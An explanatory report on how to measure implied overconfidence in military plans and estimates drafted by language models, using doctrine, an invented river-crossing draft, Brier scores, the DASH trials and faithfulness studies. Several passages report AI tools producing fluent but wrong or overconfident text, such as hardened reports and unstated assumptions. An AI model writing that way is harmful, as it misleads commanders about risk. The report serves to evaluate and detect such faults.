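# Measuring implied overconfidence in military plans and estimates written by language models

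## Military planning documents and how they convey certainty

Military staffs write planning documents full of judgments about the future, such as how the enemy will react, how long a bridge will take to build, and which of several options is most likely to work. Commanders rely on these judgments when they commit people to an operation. Few of the judgments include a number, but readers still form an impression of how sure the staff is. A claim's implied probability is the probability a reader would assign to it from the text when the text gives no figure. If the implied probability is higher than the evidence warrants, the document is overconfident, even if it never states a level of confidence.

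American staffs and staff colleges now draft some of this material with language models, which write fluently whether the evidence is good or thin. Measuring overconfidence in these drafts requires some knowledge of how staffs develop plans, because certainty can enter at several stages.

### From mission to approved course of action

US Army headquarters from battalion level upward plan using the seven-step military decision-making process. A headquarters first receives a mission from a higher headquarters. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the mission requires, what it knows about the enemy, the ground and its own forces, and what it has to assume. It then develops courses of action, which are possible ways to accomplish the mission, each detailed enough to compare with the others. The next step, analysis, is in practice a war game. Officers step through each course of action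 against an opponent played by other officers and record where problems arise. The staff compares the remaining options, the commander approves one, often with changes, and the staff turns it into an order.

The process is laborious. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook notice from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, stresses that staffs need time and training to master it and that units do better in major exercises when they have practised beforehand. Drafting software is appealing largely because it could reduce this work.

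Two Army publications govern the process. Army Doctrine Publication (ADP) 5-0, *The Operations Process*, published in July 2019, gives the principles and definitions. Field Manual (FM) 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*, gives the steps and formats. Most published commentary cites the May 2022 edition of FM 5-0, but a revision appears to have followed in November 2024, so an evaluator should check which edition a given unit uses. Joint headquarters, which command forces from more than one service, use Joint Publication (JP) 5-0, *Joint Planning*. Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* for early 2026 uses the edition of 1 July 2025. The joint process begins with "planning initiation" instead of receipt of mission, but its steps are otherwise in nearly the same order.

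NATO's joint planning doctrine also moves from mission analysis through the development and comparison of options to a commander's decision. British practice differs more at the lower levels. In 2001 the British Army introduced the Combat Estimate, a set of seven questions that a commander can work through quickly, even in contact with the enemy. The first covers the situation and how it affects the commander, and the last covers the control measures the plan needs. None of the questions explicitly mentions assumptions, so an evaluator has to read all the answers to find them in a British plan, whereas an American document often has a heading for them.

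### Four documents and their readers

A *course-of-action comparison* assesses the options against common criteria, such as speed, simplicity or expected losses, often in a matrix with weighted scores. Marine Corps University's *6-15 Comparison Matrix*, a training page, presents the matrix as an aid that shows the commander the relative merit of each option before he or she chooses one. Because the matrix shows only relative merit, the best of three poor options still ranks first. Some of the options may also not be serious alternatives. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025) draws on experience of teaching the process to describe staffs that habitually produce one option at the commander's direction and add "two throwaways". A wide margin in such a matrix is weak evidence that the top-ranked option is good.

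A *risk assessment* lists what could go wrong, rates each item by probability and severity, names measures to reduce the danger and gives the risk that remains. The Army rates probability in words, from "frequent" down to "unlikely". A commander then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or refer it to someone with more authority. Brender complains that staffs tend to treat this work as an add-on about "slips, trips, and falls". Such an assessment can rate the risk of every road accident correctly but omit the chance that the attack fails.

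A *running estimate* is a staff section's continuously updated assessment of the situation and of whether current and planned operations can be supported. The logistics section keeps one, as do intelligence, engineers and the rest. Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, in *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, an Army lessons-learned paper of August 2024, take its contents from FM 5-0:

- facts and assumptions
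- the status of friendly forces, down to units two levels below
- enemy activities and capabilities
- civil considerations
- conclusions and recommendations, with the associated risk

The commander uses the estimate to decide whether to continue, change or exploit an operation, and other sections base their work on it. In the authors' experience, staffs too often brief raw data, such as a percentage of combat power, and leave the commander to work out what it means. They argue that the commander needs to know what the facts add up to, and propose a format that puts conclusions and recommendations first.

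Leaving the working out of an estimate is sensible in a busy headquarters, but a commander who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether it rests on a guess. Villanueva and colleagues guard against this by keeping risk next to each conclusion and expecting staff officers to show their working on request. A language model's draft may have no officer who can explain it, so it makes sense to assess a running estimate twice, once as the commander sees it and once with its supporting material attached.

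A *commander's estimate* sets out the options a commander has considered and the one the commander recommends, usually to a superior, who approves it, alters it or asks for more work. An older use of the term covers the commander's whole process of reasoning toward a decision in combat. In joint planning, it is also the least detailed of four levels of plan. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning*, a publisher's summary of doctrine, lists these as commander's estimate, base plan, concept plan and operation plan. Readers of the estimate are the furthest removed from the original reports and have the least chance of noticing that a doubt has been left out.

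Three terms recur in all four documents. A *fact*, in Army usage, is a statement that is true or that the staff thinks is true at the time, so a "fact" in a plan can be wrong. An *assumption* is something the staff takes as true without proof so that planning can continue. Under doctrine, staffs should make only the assumptions they need and keep trying to replace them with facts. A *branch* is an alternative planned in case events depart from the main plan. Planners look for branches in the war game. Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists them among the war game's key results, together with "sequels", the operations that may follow the current one. A plan may lack branches because the staff held no proper war game or because it lost the notes from one.

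### How far staffs use language models

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of when officers use language models during planning. It covers the 2024–25 academic year at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a school for mid-career officers, where a small number of students had a language model tool during four of five planning exercises. Surveys and the vendor's usage records both indicated that students used it mostly in the early steps, especially mission analysis. Use declined later, though the students who kept using the tool rated its answers more highly, which Chapa and Cantu suspect was due to self-selection. Use also depended on group habits, since students with a question tended to ask each other.

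The officers' use of the tool also depended on their expertise. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to use it when the exercise put him in an unfamiliar job such as sustainment planning. In the last and largest exercise, where many students worked in their own specialities, they saw less need for the tool and often found its output redundant. This is a reasonable way to use a general-purpose assistant, but it means these officers relied on the model most where they were least able to notice an unwarranted claim, and in the step that sets the facts and assumptions for all later steps. The sample was small and the students judged quality themselves, so the pattern is worth checking elsewhere.

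One operational unit reports a similar division of labour. The 3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team of the 101st Airborne Division spent a year building language models into its staff sections and took them to an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that the brigade used the models for mission analysis and for writing orders. It could send out a warning order, which tells subordinate units to start preparing, in under half an hour, and it used AI to process more than 25,000 spot reports in ten days. It did not use the models to develop courses of action because, in Bell's view, they "don't really understand three-dimensional space", though he thought AI could help test courses of action that people had written. This is one commander's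 judgment of the tools his brigade had that spring, and he offered no side-by-side trial.

*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system built courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their courses of action were rated viable. The vendor had cleaned and reorganised the data before giving the system the problem, which removed much of what makes planning hard, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. "Viable" meant only that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces, so a viable plan could still leave its reader far too sure that it would work.

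Access to AI has widened since. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which turns intelligence and operational data into options for commanders. In August it added a version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its platform for the whole workforce. Richards and Arrington suggest starting with the running estimate when deciding where AI can help a staff most. None of these accounts gives the share of planning documents that language models now draft, and a finished document may not show which sentences a model wrote.

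### Three ways to imply certainty

An invented case shows how a short passage can convey more confidence than its evidence supports. A brigade, a force of several thousand soldiers, must cross a defended river so that the rest of its division can follow. Its staff has four pieces of evidence:

- A drone crew reported "probably one infantry company" on the far bank.
- Scouts saw the enemy's tank reserve 30 kilometres to the east two days ago.
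- Engineers found the near bank firm enough for tanks but could not reach the far bank.
- In recent exercises the bridging company took between six and ten hours to build a bridge of this length.

A language model uses this to draft a summary of the recommended course of action. H-hour is the moment the operation begins, and H+12 is twelve hours later.

> The brigade attacks across the river at H-hour. One infantry company defends the far bank, and the enemy tank reserve is too far east to intervene. The assault battalions clear the far bank by H+4, and engineers then complete the bridge in six hours. Tanks cross from H+10. If artillery damages the bridge, engineers will replace the damaged sections from stocks at the site. The brigade will secure the crossing by H+12.

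Some of the certainty comes from *assertive wording*. The draft omits the drone crew's "probably" and turns an old sighting of the reserve into a statement about where it is now and what it can do. Stating an uncertain report or judgment as fact is called hardening. A reader who has the reports can find it by comparing them with the draft.

*Missing branches* are harder to see because there is no sentence to point at. The draft does have a branch for artillery damage, which may even add to the reader's confidence by suggesting that somebody has thought about what could go wrong. It has no branch for the reserve, though tanks can cover 30 kilometres in a couple of hours and these have had two days. The term "missing branch" also covers possible events that a plan never considers, such as a sudden rise in the river.

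The plan also rests on *unstated assumptions*. It works only if the far bank can bear tanks, which nobody has checked, and the bridging company matches its best recent time. If bridging takes ten hours, the bridge won't be ready until H+14. The central claim will already have failed by then if securing the crossing depends on the tanks. The draft labels neither condition as an assumption, so nothing prompts the commander to send engineers to the far bank or ask for a second bridging company.

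The categories overlap. The enemy reserve is an example of both hardening and a missing branch, so an evaluator who simply adds up the faults will count it twice. But the categories need different fixes. Changing the last sentence to "will probably secure the crossing by H+12" would lower the implied probability, but the commander would still have no plan for the reserve and would not know that there is uncertainty about the far bank.

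Military orders use "will" to assign tasks, so a sentence containing it may not be a forecast. In an order from division, "The brigade will secure the crossing by H+12" is an instruction to the brigade, and an order full of hedges would be a bad order. In a document that recommends a course of action, the same words can be read as a forecast, because the commander is choosing between options partly on their chances of success. An evaluator has to determine whether a sentence is an instruction or a forecast before scoring it.

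### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose commanders are 95% sure after reading the draft that the brigade will secure the crossing by H+12, but the evidence supports only 70%. The 95% is the implied probability, and the 70% is the reference probability it is compared against. Implicit overconfidence is the amount by which the implied probability exceeds the reference probability, here 25 percentage points.

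A single crossing cannot show which figure was better. If the brigade succeeds, 95% looks like the better estimate, but the success may have been luck. A pattern can emerge over many claims. Probabilities are *calibrated* when they match how often the claims come true, so that about 70% of the claims given a 70% probability turn out to be true.

The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, puts a number on the error. For each claim, take the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all *N* claims:

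Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Take ten claims like the one about the crossing, of which seven come true. If the documents implied 95% for each:

(7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.2725

If they had implied 70% for each:

(7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) / 10 = 0.21

Giving every claim 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the confident documents scored in this example. The three failures account for nearly all of those documents' score, contributing about 0.90 each before averaging. The difference between the two results, 0.0625, is the square of the 25-point gap between 95% and 70%. Whenever all the claims in a group receive the same probability, the score is the squared gap between that probability and the share of claims that come true, plus an amount that depends only on that share.

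Because the gap is squared, the score does not show its direction. Documents that implied 45% for the same ten claims would also score 0.2725, even though those estimates would be much too cautious. The score also rewards distinguishing likely claims from unlikely ones, which is separate from calibration. A staff that gave 90% to the seven claims that came true and 20% to the three that failed would score 0.019, although its probabilities were a little too cautious at both ends. To measure overconfidence specifically, an evaluator should therefore report the average signed gap, implied minus reference probability, alongside the Brier score.

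## Choosing the standard against which confidence is judged

Whether a document is overconfident depends on the reference probability used to judge it. Suppose readers come away from the river-crossing draft 90% sure of its statement that "the brigade will secure the crossing by H+12". An evaluator can compare that 90% with a probability taken from what happened in an operation or exercise, repeated runs of a simulation, the judgment of experts, the evidence the model had when it wrote, or the model's own internal confidence. The invented figures below show how far the verdicts on this one sentence can differ.

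| Standard | Reference probability | Implied 0.90 minus reference | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (the crossing succeeded) | 1 | −0.10 | Whether the claim came true |
| Simulation | 0.60 | +0.30 | Whether the plan works in a modelled world |
| Expert judgment | 0.55 | +0.35 | Whether experienced planners share the confidence |
| Evidence supplied | 0.70 | +0.20 | Whether the draft went beyond its sources |
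| Internal confidence | 0.88 | +0.02 | Whether the wording matches the model's own signals |

All of these results are valid, because each comparison answers a different question. An evaluator should therefore choose the standard before scoring and name it whenever reporting a gap, since a result such as "overconfident by 0.30" means little without it.

### Separating predictions from orders

The scorer first has to set aside sentences that are orders. To classify "The brigade seizes the bridge", the scorer can imagine that the brigade fails. The sentence was an order if the natural complaint is that the brigade did not do its job, and a prediction if the complaint is that the staff got it wrong. Sentences about the enemy, the weather or the ground are nearly always claims, because the staff cannot give orders to any of them. Sentences about the force's own units are harder to classify, and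 the scorer usually has to rely on the document's purpose.

Some systems' output formats already separate commands from claims. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) described a US Army research system in which a language model wrote courses of action in a fixed format. One field held a command for each unit, such as moving to a coordinate and engaging any enemy on the way. Another held an overview explaining why the plan was feasible, meaning it could accomplish the mission with the time, space and resources available. A scorer could skip the commands and score the overview. But the prompt required the model to explain why each plan was feasible, not to assess whether it was, so good and bad plans alike would come with a claim of feasibility. Reading the prompt first can keep a scorer from blaming the model for certainty that came from the instructions.

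Ordinary staff prose mixes the two, often within a sentence, and the scorer has to pull them apart.

| Wording in the river-crossing draft | Instruction | Claim to score |
|---|---|---|
| "The brigade attacks across the river at H-hour" | Attack at H-hour | None |
| "One infantry company defends the far bank" | None | One company is there now |
| "engineers then complete the bridge in six hours" | Build the bridge | Building takes no more than six hours |
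| "engineers will replace the damaged sections from stocks at the site" | Replace damaged sections | The site has enough spare sections |
| "The brigade will secure the crossing by H+12" | Possibly a task | If the brigade follows this plan, the crossing is secure by H+12 |

Sentences containing "will" can be orders or predictions. Scoring the orders would add many easy successes to the record, because brigades usually attack when told to, but discarding every sentence with "will" would lose the most important claim in the draft. Two people should independently separate the orders from the predictions, before either knows how the operation went, and then settle their differences. This proposed procedure has not been tested on real staff documents.

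### Defining success

"Secure the crossing" also needs a definition. It could mean that tanks have reached the far bank, that no enemy can fire directly at the bridge, or that the brigade has achieved both and still has enough strength to continue. Suppose an evaluator simulates the crossing 200 times. If success means tanks across and no direct fire on the bridge by H+12, 120 runs succeed (0.60). With a limit on casualties as well, perhaps only 84 do (0.42). Without that limit but with a deadline of H+14, 156 might succeed (0.78). If the model's implied confidence is 0.90, its overconfidence therefore ranges from 0.12 to 0.48 depending on the definition, and an evaluator who picks the definition after seeing the runs can largely choose the result.

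The evaluator should first write down a definition of success, then use the same definition when asking readers how likely success is. Otherwise the implied probability and the reference refer to different events, and the difference between them is meaningless.

A game score is a poor substitute for a definition of success. Goecks and Waytowich gave their plans 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. The mission was to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the other side, but none of the listed points were for seizing the objective. Such a total can rank plans, but it can't give a probability of success until someone decides what total counts as success.

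### Outcomes, and the plans nobody carries out

Real outcomes are a good standard because they do not depend on anyone's model of the world, but it is hard to get enough of them to judge calibration. If 12 of 20 claims that read as 90% certain come true, the 95% interval (the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with that result) runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the claims as independent. If the enemy's tank reserve reaches the river, the claims about clearing the far bank, building the bridge and securing the crossing may all fail together. An evaluator may therefore learn little more from 20 claims about two operations than from two independent claims.

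Exercises supply more outcomes, but their organisers partly determine them. The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of trials comparing AI planning tools with human crews. Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, that the simulation in the third trial could not fully handle weather, so people introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. If such a closure caused a plan to fail, the failure would be partly the result of a decision someone made on the day.

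A comparison of courses of action (COAs) raises a further problem because it makes claims about every option, and the commander carries out at most one. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, told Henley that with machine planning "many COAs are explored, but only some are executed". Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools in the second trial each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, and no force could try more than a few of them.

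If the commander picks course of action 1, a sentence such as "Course of action 2 would cause twice as many casualties" cannot be checked against an outcome. An evaluator also cannot assume that the rejected options would have done about as well as the chosen one. Suppose a staff's estimates contain random errors, too high as often as too low. The option that looks best will tend to be one whose error was in its favour, so chosen plans will do worse than estimated on average, even though the staff has no bias toward optimism. A record of only the chosen plans would make this staff look worse than it is.

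Commanders also change plans when they approve them, which can make a good warning look false. If a commander reads in a draft that the enemy reserve will probably attack the bridge, and therefore blocks the road from the east, that may prevent the predicted attack.

These problems don't arise for some claims, because the commander's choice doesn't affect whether they turn out to be true. Examples are claims about the enemy's strength on the far bank or the level of the river. An evaluator can score these against what happened and use another standard for claims that depend on the choice.

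### Repeated simulation

A simulation can test options nobody chose, as many times as the evaluator likes. For the crossing, the evaluator enters the plan exactly as written. Before each run, the software picks a bridging time between six and ten hours and places the enemy reserve somewhere it could have reached in two days. It then simulates the fighting and records whether the brigade met the definition of success.

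With 120 successes in 200 runs, the reference probability is 120 / 200 = 0.60. The usual approximation gives its 95% interval:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.60 ± 0.07

That is about 0.53 to 0.67. Readers who took 0.90 from the draft are overconfident by 0.30, or by 0.23 to 0.37 if the simulated rate is the only source of uncertainty.

The interval covers only random variation between runs. Two thousand runs with the same success rate would narrow it to about 0.58 to 0.62 but wouldn't make the simulator more realistic. Suppose the software treats the far bank as firm, while engineers who know the area estimate a one-in-four chance that it is too soft for tanks. If the crossing always fails on soft ground, the probability of success falls to 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, and the draft's overconfidence rises to 0.45. The simulator could also underestimate the chance of success. If its simulated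 enemy never tires or runs short of ammunition, the true chance might be 0.80, and the draft would be overconfident by only 0.10.

The evaluator can rerun the plan under several defensible sets of assumptions and report the range of results. The evaluator can also work out how wrong the simulator would have to be to overturn the finding. For a confidence of 0.90 to be fair, 180 of the 200 runs should have succeeded, so the real brigade would have to succeed in 60 of the 80 runs that the simulator counted as failures and fail in none of the 120 it counted as successes. Someone who knows the simulator can judge whether an error of that size is believable.

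Omissions that the simulator shares with the draft are more dangerous, because the simulator's results will then match the draft's claims. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, a member of the DASH team, gives an example of what went wrong in the second trial: a tool might choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A simulator that always assumes clear skies would mark that plan as a success in 200 runs out of 200.

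COA-GPT was an early test of language-model plans in simulation. Goecks and Waytowich used GPT-4 Turbo, long since overtaken by newer models, and ran its plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The game's software controlled the enemy, whose ground units moved to fixed positions guarding the crossings while an aircraft flew a set patrol. They generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. Without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier systems that had learned the game by trial and error. The best version, which used human feedback, came within 3.4% of a human expert's mean score. But the plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did, perhaps because each unit followed a single order from start to finish.

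The fifty runs are closer to five tests than to fifty for judging how reliable the system is. The game is mostly deterministic, with chance entering mainly through weapon speed, so the spread in the results came from differences between the plans.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, makes the broader objection that the scores leave out friction and the fog of war, Carl von Clausewitz's terms for the accidents that spoil plans and the uncertainty in which commanders act. The simulation assumes that the location of every unit is known exactly, and repeated runs don't account for the chance that the simulated world is wrong. The system may therefore produce plans that are perfect for the game but useless outside it. He also compares the system's count of enemy losses with the "body count" the Pentagon used to measure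 progress in Vietnam.

Gallitelli has no measurements of how much worse the plans would do elsewhere, but Goecks and Waytowich themselves listed a more realistic enemy as future work. Plans can still be ranked within one game despite this objection, but it is much more serious for calibration, because any number of victories over an enemy who keeps to fixed positions cannot justify 90% confidence against one who manoeuvres. Using a military simulator reduces the problem but does not remove it. Yilmaz, Meyer zu Drewer and Moore have connected a language-model assistant for analysing courses of action to CAE GESI, a military simulation platform, and a probability from such a pairing would need the same checks.

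### Expert judgment and the DASH trials

Experts can also assess plans that nobody carries out, and they may notice conditions that the simulator omits, such as cloud. The DASH trials of 2025 are the most prominent recent case of people rating AI-generated plans, but the raters judged viability, which is quite different from a probability of success.

In DASH-2, in July, crews and tools had to match weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Claude said that some of the machine plans were not completely viable, and that the errors were subtle. The official account is more favorable. Henley puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance" and adds that a single change to one algorithm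 would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be right, since tools can produce unworkable plans no more often than tired people under pressure do.

DASH-3 produced viability figures of 97% for AI plans and 48% for human plans. The 97% is the result for the best of several tools, so it doesn't show how the typical tool performed. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*) that the organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48% is a fair measure of people under those conditions, but it is not a baseline for a planning staff working on familiar problems. Henley does not report who rated the plans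 or by what criteria, and Henley's account of a later sprint, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, has no comparable figures.

These results also cannot be treated as results for language models, because the trials covered AI tools in general and the published accounts do not identify which tools used a language model. The organisers specified the outputs they expected and, according to Ohlund in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, let the companies decide how to produce them.

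A viability rate can serve as the reference for the narrower claim that a plan is workable. For example, one DASH-2 tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time. If its users were 95% sure that each recommendation was workable, they were overconfident by 0.25, and the proposed fix would have cut that to less than 0.05. Nobody published how sure the users were. But DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the software often gave reasons for its rankings and that this made battle managers more confident, which is a good reason to measure their confidence in future exercises.

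To get a reference for success itself, the evaluator has to ask experts for probabilities. Each expert should answer alone, using the same evidence the model had. They should answer before reading the draft, because a fluent draft may pull their estimates toward its own. The evaluator should publish the spread of answers as well as the average. Experts can be overconfident too, and if they are, the reference will be too high and the draft will seem less overconfident than it is.

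### The evidence supplied to the model

Evaluators can also compare a draft with what a careful officer would conclude from the same documents its author had.

The standard can sometimes be calculated from the briefing. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that people and machines in DASH-3 received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets with the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. Suppose such a briefing gives a jammer a 0.8 chance of blinding a radar, and a missile a 0.7 chance of destroying the radar once it is blind. A plan that needs both has a 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 chance of working. If the model writes "the strike destroys the radar" and readers take that as near certain, the sentence implies much more confidence than the briefing supports, whether or not the strike later succeeds.

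Judging a draft's confidence against its evidence separates drafting errors from intelligence errors. The drone crew reported "probably one infantry company" defending the far bank of the river. If three companies are there, a draft that kept the crew's wording was wrong but represented its evidence accurately. If there is only one, a draft that dropped "probably" was right by luck, and a model with that habit will eventually drop the word where the uncertainty matters. An outcome-based score would reward the second draft and punish the first.

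Missing information is harder to handle. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the trials, said that some tools made inaccurate decisions because the Air Force had given them no weather variables, which a human would consider automatically. A tool without weather data could not have accounted for cloud, but a language model writing a plan could have listed clear skies as an assumption. The evaluator has to decide in advance how much of this background knowledge to expect, and reasonable evaluators will disagree.

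The evidence supplied to a drafting model is usually the fairest main standard for judging it, because this standard tests only how the model used that evidence. It also works for options the commander rejects. It cannot show whether the evidence was wrong, so a commander who wants to know whether the plan will work still needs outcomes, a simulation or experts.

### The model's internal confidence

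The last standard looks inside the model. Researchers call a text faithful when it sounds about as sure as the model's internal signals suggest the model is. For a single step of reasoning, a common measure is:

F = 1 − |D − C|

D is decisiveness, which measures how certain the wording is on a scale from 0 to 1. Another language model usually scores it. C is an estimate of the model's internal confidence on the same scale. If D is 0.9 and C is 0.6, F is 0.7. If D and C are equal, F is 1.

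The most thorough recent test is by Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, from June 2026. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The study covered seven models, including some non-reasoning ones for comparison, on five sets of problems in mathematics, science, law and general reasoning, with about 750 to 1,000 examples per test. Since nobody can read C directly, Gani and colleagues estimated it in three ways:

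- from the model's hidden states (its internal numerical activity) together with its word probabilities, carrying doubt forward from earlier steps
- from how strongly the model favoured a few candidates for each next word
- from repetition, by restarting the model ten times at the same point and counting how many continuations agreed with the original step

The estimates of internal confidence often disagreed. On average across the problem sets, the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B was more confident than a smaller DeepSeek model according to the hidden-state and repetition methods, but less confident according to next-word probabilities. Which of the two was more faithful also depended on the method. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, QwQ-32B's wording scored 0.545 for decisiveness, while its internal confidence was 0.820, 0.607 or 0.700, depending on the method.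 Its wording therefore understated its confidence by between 0.062 and 0.275. An evaluator who reports one such estimate as the model's true confidence is overstating the evidence.

Gani and colleagues prompted reasoning models to use wording that reflected their confidence, and then added a system prompt telling the models that they had good insight into their own certainty. The second approach had worked on models without reasoning training. On the reasoning models, both approaches left average faithfulness almost unchanged under all three estimates, though accuracy improved.

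Reasoning training could widen the gap between the confidence a model expresses and its internal confidence. On graduate-level science questions, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on reasoning examples used much more hesitant language than the original (decisiveness of 0.463 versus 0.804), but its hidden-state confidence was slightly higher (0.888 versus 0.841). Hesitant language in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence of lower internal confidence.

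A perfectly faithful draft can still be overconfident, because F compares the draft's wording only with the model's internal confidence. If that confidence in the river crossing is 0.90 and the draft sounds 0.90 sure, F is 1, even though the simulation gives the crossing a 0.60 chance of success. If the same model had written a draft that sounded 0.60 sure, the wording would have matched the simulation, but F would have dropped to 0.7.

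The study includes a real case similar to this. The small DeepSeek model answered 6.3% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions correctly, but its average decisiveness was 0.680 and its average hidden-state confidence was 0.714. On average, its wording roughly matched its hidden-state confidence, which was far too high for its accuracy. The study's faithfulness score for this case, which is based on differences at each step, was a more moderate 0.760. Decisiveness here describes the steps of the reasoning, some of which may be sound even when the final answer is wrong, so subtracting 0.063 from 0.680 does not give a clean measure of overconfidence.

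Internal confidence is most useful for finding the cause of a problem. If a draft sounds more confident than the model's internal signals indicate, better wording may fix it. If both are too high, the model needs better evidence or an outside check. Evaluators of commercial models will often be unable to tell these cases apart, since they rarely have access to hidden states and may not see word probabilities either. Without both, they can only use repetition, which had the weakest relationship of the three estimates with how decisive the text sounded.

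## Scoring the wording of individual claims

Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie served on the staff of the 101st Airborne brigade that took language models to Fort Polk in 2026. They write for Modern War Institute that the most dangerous fault in the models' output was "hidden confidence", meaning polished text in the right style that was factually wrong. Drafts contained incorrect unit designations, time-distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes, and plausibly named control measures (map lines and areas that coordinate units) that were not in the original order. The section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the output as already checked. The captains describe the kinds of error to look for but give no counts to show how common they are.

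A scorer who looked only at the wording would have missed all of them, because "Tanks reach the river by H+2" sounds equally certain whether the drive takes two hours or three. The scorer could detect the overconfidence only by comparing the claim with a reference probability.

### From a paragraph to scored claims

An evaluator can get from a draft to a measured gap in five steps:

1. Split the text into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
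2. Drop the orders, but keep any predictions inside them.
3. Attach each hedge to the claim it governs, and note whose claim it is.
4. Score each claim's decisiveness from 0 to 1, using human raters or a judge model (a language model that does the rating).
5. Subtract the reference probability from the score.

The last step uses decisiveness as a stand-in for the probability a reader would assign to the claim, which is convenient but needs checking against real readers' judgments. Researchers developed most of these methods for short answers to factual questions, and the proposal to combine them for planning documents is untested.

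Splitting sentences into claims matters because a hedge often covers only part of a sentence. In "The enemy probably has one company on the far bank and cannot reinforce it", "probably" applies to the first claim but not the second, and a single score would hide that difference. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reprints a judge prompt from earlier work that extracts each claim and scores it in one pass. In one of the prompt's examples, an answer that places an event in either the first or the second episode of a television season becomes two claims, each with a score of 0.5. "The reserve will attack from the north or the east" would split the same way.

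Negative hedges can invert a score. The judge prompt that Gani and colleagues used for decisiveness includes a sample sentence saying there is "little chance" that anyone other than a named writer directed a film, with a score of 0.129. That score fits the phrase "little chance", but the sentence leaves a reader nearly certain that the writer was the director. A staff might likewise write that the enemy reserve is "unlikely" to reach the river. The plan depends on the reserve staying away, so the scorer should restate the claim as "the reserve will not reach the river" and give it about 0.8.

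A draft can also repeat a claim without endorsing it, as in "The drone crew reported one company." *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) reports an experiment with errors planted in a system of cooperating language-model agents. The original judge model counted an error against an agent even when the agent was only reporting what a teammate had said. Three new judges matched the original fairly well when they counted every mention of an error, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 to 0.72 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa fell to between 0.36 and 0.41 when they counted only what the agent itself asserted. In a plan, the scorer should record reported claims separately and treat a reported claim as the draft's own once the plan relies on it.

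Admissions of ignorance also need their own category. The prompt from Gani and colleagues scores "not enough information" as 1.0, presumably because the statement is firm, whereas Tao and colleagues told their human raters to score refusals as 0. Under the first rule, adding "We do not know whether the far bank can bear tanks" could raise a draft's average decisiveness even though it makes the draft more honest. The simplest solution is to count such sentences separately and leave them out of the average.

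### Word lists, trained scorers and judge models

The simplest scorer is a list of hedge words with a number for each. It takes very little compute, and anyone can check its results. But staff prose uses many of the same words for other purposes. "Most likely enemy course of action" is a standard label, "unlikely" can be a rating on the Army's risk scale, and "may" can grant permission. A list also misses doubt expressed without a hedge word, such as "the last sighting is two days old".

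Trained scorers learn from texts that people have rated. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), had fourteen coders rate the assertiveness of 800 texts, including newspaper comments, scientific writing and arguments by a language model. They trained GPT-4o on the ratings, and its squared error was less than half that of earlier scorers. When they left one type of text out of the training and tested on it, the GPT-4o scorer did worst on the language model's arguments, so an off-the-shelf scorer may do poorly on machine-written plans. A later version based on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model did about equally well on all five types of text.

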